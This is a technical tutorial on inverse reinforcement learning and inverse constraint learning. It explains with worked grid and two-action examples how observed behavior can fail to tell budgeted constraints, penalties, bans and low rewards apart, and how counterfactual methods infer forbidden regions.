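# Telling constraints from rewards in observed behavior

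## Rewards, constraints and what it means to identify them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and inverse constraint learning (ICL) are methods for explaining an agent's observed behavior. IRL looks for a reward that the behavior maximizes, while ICL looks for a limit that the agent respects as it pursues a reward. Both are useful when people can demonstrate good behavior more easily than they can write down the rule behind it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. A skilled driver can avoid such terrain but would struggle to define it precisely.

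One behavior often has several possible explanations. A robot that never crosses a lawn may be forbidden to, may face a penalty for each crossing, or may have nothing to gain by crossing. The difference has no consequences until the robot gets a new task or someone applies what they learned from it to a different machine.

### Behavior as a set of frequencies

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It collects a reward that depends on the state and action, then moves to a new state with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend only on the state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as a reward now. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total discounted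 reward.

Suppose the robot has two states, path and lawn. From either, it can step to the path or the lawn, and the step always succeeds. It earns 1 for each step it begins on the path and 2 for each step it begins on the lawn, where it covers more ground. It starts on the path, and γ is 0.9.

A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency of each state-action pair:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

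The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. If the robot heads for the lawn at once and stays there, its first step has weight 0.1 and all later steps together have weight 0.9. Here is how three policies compare.

| Policy | Path, to path | Path, to lawn | Lawn, to path | Lawn, to lawn | Reward | Share on lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the lawn and stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
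| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

The reward column is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that pair, so expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, as is any expected cost. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses this linearity to turn a problem that is awkward to work with in terms of policies into a linear program. Dividing a pair's frequency by the total frequency of its state recovers the policy (0.275 out of 0.55 is one half), but only in states the agent visits. The frequencies of the robot that stays on the path don't show what it would do on the grass.

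### Constraints, budgets and penalties

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs to the model, each with a budget. The agent maximizes expected reward among the policies whose expected discounted cost stays within budget. Suppose every step on the lawn costs 1, so that the expected cost is the share of time on the lawn, and the budget is 0.45. A robot with lawn share x earns 1 + x, so the most it can earn within the budget is 1.45, which the coin-tossing policy achieves. The constraint is active because the robot uses its whole budget and would behave differently if the budget were larger.

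A budget limits an average, so it permits even very costly actions if they are rare enough, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A hard constraint permits no costly actions at all, and Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write it as a condition that must hold with probability one at every step. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero has the same effect, because the average can be zero only if the agent never incurs a cost. Much of the literature calls budgeted constraints "soft", which is a little misleading because no reward, however large, makes a lawn share of 0.46 permissible for the robot.

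Unlike a ban, a penalty is a fixed amount subtracted from the reward, so a large enough reward outweighs it. With a penalty of 1.5 per step on the lawn, the robot nets 0.5 per step there and stays on the path, just as it would under a ban. It would also stay on the path with no ban or penalty if the reward on the lawn were only 0.5 per step. If the reward on the lawn rises from 2 to 5, the robot with the penalty nets 3.5 per step and walks onto the grass, while the robot under the ban stays on the path.

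Still, every budget has a multiplier, which is the reward gained per unit of extra budget. If the robot's budget rises from 0.45 to 0.46, its reward rises from 1.45 to 1.46, so the multiplier is 1. If a penalty of 1 per unit of cost replaces the budget, a step on the lawn nets 1, the same as a step on the path. Tossing a coin is then optimal again, but so is every other policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the best policy within the budget also maximizes reward minus the multiplier times cost. The multiplier depends on the whole problem, not only on the constraint. If a step on the lawn earned 5, the same budget of 0.45 would have a multiplier of 4.

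### Inferring a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer has demonstrations from an expert, an agent whose behavior the observer assumes is optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward that would make this behavior optimal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the problem has no unique answer even when the observer knows the optimal behavior perfectly.

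The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. All policies are then equally good, including the expert's, so the observer has learned nothing. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are best, because it raises the value of all policies by the same amount. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are best either.

A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state and define a new reward

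r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs until only Φ at the starting state is left, and no action can affect that. Take Φ = 0 on the path and Φ = 10 on the lawn. Staying on the path still pays 1, but stepping from the path onto the lawn now pays −8, stepping back pays 12 and remaining on the lawn pays 3. Put these numbers through the table above and the three policies still earn 1, 1.9 and 1.45. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers an intuition for this: the 2024 paper shows that shaping, combined with multiplication by a positive number, amounts to rescaling and shifting the total return of each trajectory from a given start.

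A single entry in a reward table is poor evidence of a prohibition. The robot with this reward goes straight onto the grass, even though anyone who found the −8 in a learned reward would probably read it as a penalty for entering the lawn.

Part of the ambiguity goes away if the expert is somewhat random in a particular way. An entropy-regularized expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its own choices, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) in each state. The optimal policy then has the form

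π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterward, bonuses included. Every available action keeps some probability. One need not believe that the expert enjoys randomness. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the formula also describes an agent that always picks its best option after a random shock to the value of each, a model that economists have used for decades, and that no amount of behavioral data can tell the two models apart.

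With the original rewards and no constraint, such a robot steps to the lawn 71% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 86%, and setting them all to zero lowers it to 50%. So the scale of the reward now affects the behavior, and the all-zero reward fits only a robot that chooses its actions uniformly at random. Shaping still leaves the policy unchanged, because it adds the same Φ(s) to the value of every action in a state, and the common factor cancels in the formula. According to Cao and colleagues, and to Magnac and Thesmar in econometrics before them, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full set of candidates, which is log π(a|s) times the weight on the entropy bonus, together with every reward that shaping can produce from it. *Fast Rates for Inverse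 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can also take any value in places the expert never reaches.

A finite penalty makes this kind of expert less likely to step onto the lawn, while a ban makes it impossible, so a single step there rules out a ban. But a large penalty can be hard to tell from a ban when data is limited. With a penalty of 1.5, the robot steps onto the lawn 39% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from a ban. With a penalty of 11, it does so about once in 8,100 steps, so an observer with a few hundred steps of data will almost certainly see none.

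More data or added assumptions can reduce the remaining ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant. How to choose those environments is still an open question, which *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses for cases where demonstrations are expensive. Economists tend to fix part of the reward in advance. A well-known study of bus maintenance that Kang cites includes the cost of a new engine in its model. Once the payoff of one action in each state is known, the data determine all the others.

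### Inferring a constraint

ICL usually fixes much more than that, taking the entire task reward as known and inferring only the constraint the expert was obeying. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers do this because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward makes the problem better posed.

When the observer knows the reward, any reward the expert forgoes is evidence of a constraint. If the observer knows that the reward is 2 on the lawn and 1 on the path, then a robot that stays on the path is getting 1 when it could get 1.9, so something must be keeping it off the lawn. An observer who does not know the rewards could explain the same behavior by a low reward on the lawn. Most ICL algorithms automate this reasoning. They train a policy under the current guess at the constraint, add to the constraint whatever that policy does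 and the expert does not, and repeat.

Even when the reward is known, several different constraints can explain the same behavior. Liu and colleagues draw a path that bends around the middle of a grid on its way to the goal. An obstacle in the middle row explains the detour. Obstacles in the top or bottom row are equally consistent with the path, because the expert had no reason to go there anyway. At the extreme, everywhere the expert did not visit could be off limits. The common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that accounts for the behavior. This preference is sensible, but it is an assumption added to the observations, and it would miss a real obstacle in the bottom row.

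It is still standard to assume that the reward is known. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) do so in their main problem and leave unknown rewards to an appendix. Others have begun to drop this assumption. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls it restrictive, and sorts demonstrations from different experts into groups to learn each group's preferences along with the constraints that all the groups share.

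### Three goals under one name

"Learning the constraint" can mean at least three things. It can mean recovering the constraint the expert actually obeyed, or reproducing the expert's behavior in the setting where it was demonstrated. It can also mean transfer, which is acting safely under a new reward or new dynamics without giving up more reward than the constraint requires. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next.

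A learner that knows the constraint perfectly may still not reproduce the behavior. Suppose it knows the robot's rewards, lawn cost and budget of 0.45 exactly. Instead of tossing a coin, it could move onto the lawn with probability 1/11 at each step and never leave. Its lawn share of 0.45 and reward of 1.45 would match the expert's, but it would behave very differently. An entropy bonus would rule this out by making the optimum unique. Constrained policies are also hard to train in practice. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that the learned policy may not match the expert's even when the learned constraint matches the true one.

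Matching the expert's behavior also does not show that the inferred constraint is right. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who avoids failure behaves identically to one who avoids every state from which failure is inevitable. These two sets of states differ, sometimes greatly, and safe demonstrations alone cannot show which one the expert meant to avoid.

The step from imitation to transfer is the riskiest. The robot behaves exactly the same under the shaped reward as under the original, but only with the dynamics for which the shaping was worked out. If the ground becomes so slippery that a step onto the lawn succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the robot on the path, the two rewards lead to different behavior. Under the original reward, a failed attempt carries no penalty, so the robot does best to keep trying, for a reward of about 1.47 compared with 1 for staying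 put. Under the shaped reward, every attempt gives −8, so the robot never leaves the path.

Experiments show the same gap. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares a constraint learner with an imitation method that adds a learned term to the known reward. The two did equally well in the original setting, but the imitation method failed completely when what each had learned was transferred to agents with different bodies or different rewards. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that most earlier work tested inferred constraints only in the environment where they were learned.

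A learner can sometimes stay safe in a new setting without knowing the constraint. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes an approach that treats all unseen behavior as unsafe and only lets the learner mix trajectories that experts have already shown to be safe. Yue and colleagues note that a learner can always stay safe by blocking every action that departs from the demonstrations, but that this makes it worse at the new task.

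## One choice, two explanations: a constraint and a penalty that produce the same behavior

A budgeted constraint and a penalty can produce exactly the same behavior, so an observer could not tell them apart even with unlimited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first earns 0 and the second earns 2, but the agent may take the second at most three quarters of the time. There is only one state, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each action.

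The agent is entropy-regularized. If it takes the second action with probability p, its objective, using natural logarithms, is

J(p) = 2p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function is 2 − ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls as p grows. Without a constraint, the agent does best where the slope is zero. The odds p/(1 − p) are then e², or about 7.4, so the agent takes the second action 88% of the time. The constraint limits it to 75%, where the slope is 2 − ln 3, or about 0.90. Because the slope is still positive there, every smaller p is worse, and the agent uses its whole budget.

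Suppose a second agent has no constraint but incurs a penalty c each time it takes the second action. The action's net reward is 2 − c, so the best odds of taking it are e^(2 − c). A probability of 75% means odds of 3, which requires c = 2 − ln 3, the same 0.90 as before. The two agents are equally likely to produce any given record of choices.

The two numbers match because the slope at the budget is the multiplier, and a penalty of that size removes the agent's reason to go past 75%.

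As with the robot on the path, a lower reward would also explain the behavior. The second action may earn a reward of ln 3, or about 1.10, and only an observer who knows the reward can rule this out.

### Why a matching penalty exists

Yue and colleagues ask whether constraint signals can be embedded in a reward function. For budgeted constraints, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that they can, as long as the dynamics and the budget stay the same. Let M be the set of all occupancy measures that the dynamics allow, and F the set of those that also stay within budget. Write r for the reward, Ψ for the cost, ξ* for the multiplier and f for the regularization, which for this agent is minus the entropy bonus. Their result is

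argmax over μ in F of [r·μ − f(μ)] = argmax over μ in M of [(r − ξ*Ψ)·μ − f(μ)]

The best behavior within the budget is also the best behavior without a budget if we subtract the multiplier from the agent's reward for each unit of cost. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

The result needs two conditions. The first is Slater's condition, which *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) states as the existence of a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. In the example, any policy that takes the second action less than 75% of the time does this. The second condition is that f is strictly convex, meaning that f at a weighted average of two different occupancy measures is always lower than the same weighted average of their f values. The entropy bonus satisfies this condition.

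The proof starts from a function called the Lagrangian:

L(μ, ξ) = r·μ − f(μ) + ξ(b − Ψ·μ)

Here b is the budget. L subtracts ξ for each unit of cost above the budget and adds ξ for each unit below it. Slater's condition guarantees that for some value ξ*, the constrained optimum also maximizes L over all of M. Since ξ*b is a constant, maximizing L at ξ* is the same as maximizing reward minus ξ* times cost. The constrained optimum is therefore an optimum of the penalized problem, and strict convexity ensures that it is the only one.

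Without strict convexity, the last step fails. The constrained optimum is still one of the penalized optima, but there may be others, and some of those may break the constraint. For example, the robot with a lawn budget had no entropy bonus, and every policy was optimal at a penalty equal to the multiplier. Without its entropy bonus, the two-action agent would also find every policy optimal at a penalty of 2. It would always take the second action at 1.99 and never take it at 2.01, so no penalty makes 75% the only optimum.

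This applies beyond these two examples. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomize, while some CMDPs have only randomized optimal policies. For those CMDPs, no fixed reward can make the constrained solution the only optimal policy.

The problem also shows up in training. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated walker that must walk while keeping its height below a limit. Standard methods adjust the policy and the penalty weight together, and in theory only the average over all of training approaches the right solution. In a single run, the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging over several runs hid these swings and made the results look stable.

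### What happens when the reward changes

The entropy-regularized agents behave identically only when the second action earns 2. The table shows how often each would take that action at other rewards, with the budget held at 75% and the penalty at 0.90.

| Reward for the second action | No constraint or penalty | Constraint | Penalty | Multiplier of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 40% | 0 |
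| 1.5 | 82% | 75% | 65% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 75% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 96% | 2.90 |

At a reward of 4, the constrained agent still takes the action 75% of the time, while the penalized agent's rate rises to 96%. At a reward of 0.5, the constrained agent doesn't need its full budget, so it behaves as if the constraint did not exist. The penalized agent still incurs a 0.90 penalty each time it takes the action, so it takes it only 40% of the time.

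An observer who mistakes the constraint for a penalty will therefore make two kinds of error. A machine built on the inferred penalty would exceed the budget when the reward is high. When the reward is low, it would avoid a permissible action and lose about 0.10 of the 0.97 attainable under the agent's objective.

The last column shows the reason for the difference. A constraint acts like a penalty that grows when the action becomes more attractive and falls to zero when the budget no longer limits the choice, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same. Engineers use the same idea to enforce constraints in training. *Position* (2025), a deep learning paper, describes the Lagrangian approach as turning a penalty's fixed coefficients into multipliers that adapt during training. In heating and cooling control, *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026)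 compares a fixed penalty with a multiplier that increases while the average violation is above a threshold. Once training ends, however, the multiplier is also fixed, and it suits only the problem that produced it.

A new reward can separate the explanations quickly. Suppose the reward is 4 and the observer sees 20 choices. The observer calls the agent penalized if it takes the second action at least 18 times, and constrained otherwise. This rule correctly identifies a penalized agent about 95% of the time and a constrained one about 91% of the time. At a reward of 2, even a million choices would not distinguish the two explanations.

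The constraint can also change. If someone lifts it, the constrained agent moves from 75% to 88%, while the penalized agent stays where it was. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give two caveats about ignoring constraints and learning the net reward by ordinary IRL. One is that this reward may be wrong once the constraint is gone. The other is that the learner must be able to represent the penalty. If its rewards can depend only on certain features of a state, there may be no way to attach the penalty to the right behavior.

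Under a constraint, an agent's behavior in a state can depend on how often it starts there. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which an agent starts in a left or a right state and only its immediate reward counts. In the left state it can stay for 0 or move right for 1. In the right state it can only stay, which earns 1. A second score gives −1 for moving and +1 for being in the right state, and its average must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left half the time, it can always move. If it starts there three quarters of the time, it can move on only a third of those occasions, and if it always starts there, it can never move. The rewards are the same in all three cases, and a fixed penalty for moving would give the agent no reason to behave differently in the left state just because it starts there more often.

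### Bans and very large penalties

A ban on the second action sets the budget to zero. No finite penalty c is quite equivalent for an entropy-regularized agent, which still takes the action with probability

p = e^(2 − c) / (1 + e^(2 − c))

The theorem does not apply to a ban because Slater's condition requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with slack. No policy can do this for a ban, since an agent cannot take the banned action fewer than zero times.

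The multiplier grows without limit as the budget approaches zero. For any active budget b in the example, it is 2 − ln(b/(1 − b)), which is about 4.2 for a budget of 10%, 6.6 for 1% and 8.9 for 0.1%. A bound proved by Ying and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. For any policy that uses less than the full budget, the multiplier is at most the policy's shortfall from the constrained optimum divided by the unused budget. With a budget of 75%, tossing a fair coin leaves 0.25 unused and falls short by about 0.37, so the multiplier is at most 1.48. Under a ban, no policy has any unused budget, so the bound does not apply.

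Without an entropy bonus, by contrast, any penalty above 2 stops the agent from ever taking the second action, exactly as a ban would, but no penalty could hold it to 75%. Moskovitz and colleagues note that a fixed reward can come close to solving a constrained problem when the constraint's threshold is extreme. *ROSARL* (2023) uses a penalty instead of a constraint to keep agents safe. It sets the penalty according to the environment's size and controllability, and proves that this minimizes the probability of reaching unsafe states. Whether a penalty can match a ban exactly therefore depends on how the observer models the agent's randomness.

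The two-action agent shows how much data it takes to tell a large penalty from a ban. With a reward of 2 and a penalty of 12, the second action nets −10, and the entropy-regularized agent takes it about once in 22,000 choices. The chance that it is absent from 1,000 choices is

(1 − p)^1000 ≈ 0.956

Under a ban, the chance of seeing 1,000 choices without the action is 1, so seeing them favors the ban over the penalty by a factor of only 1.05. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would give the ban a probability of 51%. Under the penalty, the observer would need about 66,000 choices to have a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once, and each additional unit of penalty multiplies that number by about 2.7.

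The data can still rule out small penalties. If the penalty were below about 7.8, the chance of never seeing the second action in 1,000 choices would be less than 5%. With a million choices, the cutoff rises only to about 14.7. So an observer who knows the reward can put a lower bound on the penalty but cannot conclude that it is infinite. Fitting the penalty by maximum likelihood doesn't solve the problem, because as long as the action never appears, a larger penalty always fits slightly better and the estimate grows without limit.

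Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this comparison by considering only hard bans. They assume that the reward is known and that, when outcomes are certain, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Banning trajectories with total probability q therefore makes each remaining trajectory 1/(1 − q) times as likely. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the ban that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration, stopping when the improvement in fit is too small.

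They tested it on a nine-by-nine grid where the agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and prefers short routes. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent on this route would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. More demonstrations reduced the share of false bans. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold for adding bans, the algorithm could match the data closely, but many of the bans it inferred were false.

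The same calculation would lead to inferring a ban in the two-action example. Without a ban or penalty, the agent would take the second action 88% of the time, so a ban on it makes each observed choice of the first action 8.4 times as likely. After a few such choices, there is overwhelming evidence that the agent is restricted in some way. The evidence would be just as strong if the agent instead faced a penalty of 12, which the method does not consider. If the reward for the second action later rises to 15, the agent with that penalty will take this supposedly banned action 95% of the time.

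## Forbidden or merely useless: what planned paths reveal when the task cost is known

When the observer knows the task cost, an expert's avoiding a region is evidence that the region is forbidden only if a path through it would have had a lower cost. This test is counterfactual: it compares the path the expert took with paths it could have taken. If going through the region would not have lowered the cost, the expert had no reason to enter, and we would expect it to stay out whether or not the region was forbidden.

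A grid of nine cells is enough to show the difference. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and each step costs 1. Its task is to get from the bottom-left cell to the bottom-right cell at the lowest total cost. Two cells are forbidden, but the observer doesn't know which.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Middle | allowed | allowed | allowed |
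| Bottom | start | forbidden | goal |

The direct route through the bottom-center cell takes two steps, but the expert goes up, right twice and down, which takes four. The direct route is the only one shorter than four steps. Its other two cells are the start and the goal, which the expert may enter, so the bottom-center cell must be forbidden.

We can't tell from the expert's path whether the top-left corner is forbidden. Any route through it takes at least six steps, so the expert would avoid it even if it were allowed. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of forbidden cells. The path shows that five cells are allowed, which leaves 16 sets, and the shortcut the expert didn't take reduces these to 8, which differ only in the top row.

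Demonstrations of other tasks can shrink this list, but they can never show whether the corner is forbidden. A trip from the top-center cell to the top-right cell would show that both are allowed. But a path through the corner has to enter from one neighboring cell and leave by the other, and going through the middle of the grid instead takes the same number of steps. Allowing the corner would therefore never shorten a trip between allowed cells. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a way to choose new starts and goals so that the next demonstrations run right up against the uncertain region. This helps only if crossing the region would give the expert a better path for some task.

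### Explaining why each cheaper path is unsafe

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns the counterfactual test into an algorithm for robots. It assumes the observer knows each task's cost, start and goal, as well as the robot's dynamics and control limits.

Write c(ξ) for the cost of a trajectory ξ, and ξ* for an optimal demonstration. The algorithm looks for trajectories in the set

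{ξ : c(ξ) < c(ξ*), and ξ satisfies all the known constraints}

Every trajectory in this set must break the unknown constraint, since the expert would otherwise have preferred it. On a small grid, we can list them all. A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many, so the algorithm takes a random sample. It starts with one trajectory in the set, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it in the set, and repeats.

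When the expert passes up a trajectory with a lower task cost, an observer can infer only that at least one state on it is unsafe. Suppose the grid had a fourth column, so that two cells lay between the start and the goal. If the expert still went over the top, the left cell, the right cell, or both could be forbidden. An observer who marked both as forbidden might rule out a safe cell.

Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and handle this ambiguity with an integer program. Each cell z gets a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The values must satisfy two conditions:

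Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory

Each solution is a possible explanation of the behavior. To find the cells that are unsafe in every solution, the algorithm sets one cell at a time to safe and checks whether a solution still exists. If none does, the cell is guaranteed to be unsafe. This is true of the bottom-center cell in the three-column grid, because nothing else could explain why the expert didn't take the shortcut. The test gives no such guarantee for either of the two cells in the wider grid.

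The algorithm can also narrow down which states are unsafe by changing only one point of a demonstration. If the resulting trajectory has a lower task cost, the new point must be unsafe. Long trajectories are much weaker evidence because so many of their states could be the unsafe one.

Chou and colleagues tried this on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region and diagonal moves. There were initially 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations reduced this to 256 when the observer used only the fact that they were safe, and to 3 when it also used the lower-cost paths not taken. The 3 remaining sets differed only in two cells. No task has a lower-cost path that goes through just one of those cells, so further demonstrations could not rule out any of the 3.

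They also prove that whenever a robot moves at most Δx in one time step, the only states that can be guaranteed unsafe lie within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. To be sure that a state is unsafe, the observer must know that every other state on some trajectory with a lower task cost is safe. The state just before it on that trajectory is then safe and at most Δx away, so the edge of the unsafe set must lie between them. As the time steps get shorter, the region that can be guaranteed unsafe shrinks to the edge. A robot that always drives around a lake therefore provides no proof that an island in the middle is off limits.

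Often the observer can't learn even the whole outer layer. If cost is path length, a robot driving alongside a long straight wall has no shorter path that enters the wall at only one point. In the experiments, the set of cells guaranteed to be unsafe tended to be much smaller than the true unsafe set. When the algorithm preferred solutions in which neighboring cells have the same status, it could fill in the rest, and it recovered a U-shaped region without error, but the interior then comes from an assumption about what unsafe regions look like.

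The test also depends on how good the expert is. If a demonstration may cost up to 1 + δ times the optimum, the observer can be certain that a trajectory is unsafe only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. On the nine-cell grid, an expert that may take up to twice as many steps as necessary (δ = 1) could choose the four-step route even if the shortcut were safe, so the choice would not show that the shortcut is forbidden. When Chou and colleagues used human driving in a simulator, they treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if it cost less than 90% of the human's trajectory, and gave those between 90% and 100% a lower probability of being unsafe. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments.

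### Why unvisited places end up forbidden

The likelihood method of Scobee and Sastry also compares the expert's path with alternatives, but it counts all of them, including those with a higher task cost. It can therefore learn about regions that are no use to the expert, though it is also prone to marking places as forbidden just because nobody went there.

Under their assumption that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, each extra step on the nine-cell grid makes a route e times less likely. Eleven routes lead from start to goal without visiting any cell twice. The table shows how likely the expert's four-step route is among them, depending on which cells the observer assumes are forbidden.

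| Cells supposed forbidden | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Bottom center | 71% |
| Bottom center and top-left corner (the truth) | 88% |
| Bottom center and top center | 100% |

The best explanation of a single demonstration wrongly includes a ban on the top-center cell. Once the shortcut is closed, every remaining alternative passes through that cell, so forbidding it leaves only the expert's route.

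The same thing happens in general, because ruling out alternatives makes the demonstrations more likely. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs can be a constraint, the optimal solution is always to forbid every pair that the demonstrations don't contain. Their algorithm uses a stopping threshold to guard against this. On the nine-cell grid, the false ban raises the log-likelihood by 0.34. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would accept the ban after one demonstration.

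More demonstrations would correct this mistake. An expert that behaves as the model assumes takes the longer route through the top-center and top-right cells on about 12% of its trips, and a single such trip shows that both cells are allowed. The observer can even learn whether the corner is forbidden. If it were allowed, the expert would pass through it on about 19% of trips, so the chance of never seeing it there in 20 trips would be only 1.4%.

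This evidence depends entirely on the mistakes the expert is assumed to make. If each step mattered twice as much to the expert, it would visit an open corner on only 3.5% of trips, and 20 trips without a visit would have a probability of 49%. An expert that always took the shortest route would never go there. Scobee and Sastry assume that the given reward already reflects how random the expert is, so an observer who misjudges that randomness will also misjudge how strongly the absence of visits suggests a constraint.

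The researchers also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, then looked for constraints that would explain the new paths. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but marked only some of its cells because those constraints already made visits to the rest unlikely. It also added three constraints where there was no obstacle.

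Some recent methods treat unfamiliar states as possibly unsafe. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrated behavior, and use that estimate as a measure of safety. They do not try to recover the constraint itself. They warn that multiplying these scores along a whole trajectory can make an agent very conservative, since one unfamiliar step can give the entire trajectory a low score. If every step scored 0.99, a trajectory of 100 steps would still score only 0.37. Their method judges individual steps instead, which gives the agent a chance to return to familiar states. But a familiarity score can't distinguish forbidden states from useless ones, because the expert visits neither the shortcut nor the corner.

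### An avoided action that pays no better

Yue and colleagues state the counterfactual test for general CMDPs as a lemma about which cost functions can explain an expert. The lemma uses the advantage of an action, which is the change in total reward if the agent takes that action once and then follows the expert's policy, instead of following it from the start. The advantage for cost is defined the same way. A cost function is feasible, meaning that it explains the expert, exactly when every action satisfies the condition for its row.

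| Action | Reward advantage | Required cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | any | zero |
| The expert avoids it | positive | positive |
| The expert avoids it | zero or negative | zero or negative |

The lemma covers hard constraints, and also budgeted ones if the expert doesn't randomize, so it doesn't cover the robot that tosses a coin to stay within its lawn budget.

The second row is sound for hard constraints. If an avoided action would yield more reward and had no constraint cost, the expert could do better by taking it, so the expert would not be optimal. This identifies the exact action that is forbidden, but only because the lemma assumes that the observer knows what the expert would do in every state, including those it never visits.

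The third row does not follow from the expert's behavior. Under a hard constraint, costs are never negative and the expert incurs none, so a cost advantage of zero or less must be exactly zero. The lemma therefore implies that every avoided action that yields no more reward is permissible. The corner of the nine-cell grid is a counterexample. From the middle-left cell, the expert reaches the goal in three steps. Stepping up into the corner first would take five, so that step has a reward advantage of −2 and, by the third row, must have no cost. But the true constraint forbids it. The expert's path is optimal under the true constraint, which is all that the paper's definition of a feasible cost function requires, so the true cost function fits the definition but violates the lemma.

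The missing premise is in the lemma's source, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. There, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) count a cost function as feasible only if it also forbids as little as possible, measured by the number of state-action pairs with a positive cost advantage. This is the usual preference for the smallest constraint, and it is why they do not use lower-paying behavior to expand the set of costs. It also explains the third row, since a ban on the corner would add forbidden pairs without explaining anything. The sign in that row is therefore assumed rather than inferred from the expert's behavior.

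The algorithm of Chou and colleagues leaves the corner undecided, so a cautious designer can keep a robot out of it until there is better evidence. A learner that takes the third row literally would mark the corner as safe, and a robot relying on that result might go through it on the next task.

The informal explanation in the 2024 paper is also wrong about ties. According to it, a path must violate the constraint if it earns the same reward as the expert's path without overlapping it. The lemma itself puts such actions in the third row, which is more sensible. An expert going from the middle of the nine-cell grid to the top-right cell can go up first or right first, and both routes take two steps. If it always goes right first, that may just be habit. An observer could infer something from it only by knowing that the expert breaks ties at random. In that case, if both routes were allowed,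 the probability of the expert going right first on ten trips in a row would be about one in a thousand.

### Counterfactuals from a learned model

So far, the observer has needed to know the dynamics to work out what the expert could have done. Zhang and colleagues instead learn the dynamics from the demonstrations. Their method, CF-KKT, can learn a constraint without examples of unsafe behavior and without exploring the environment.

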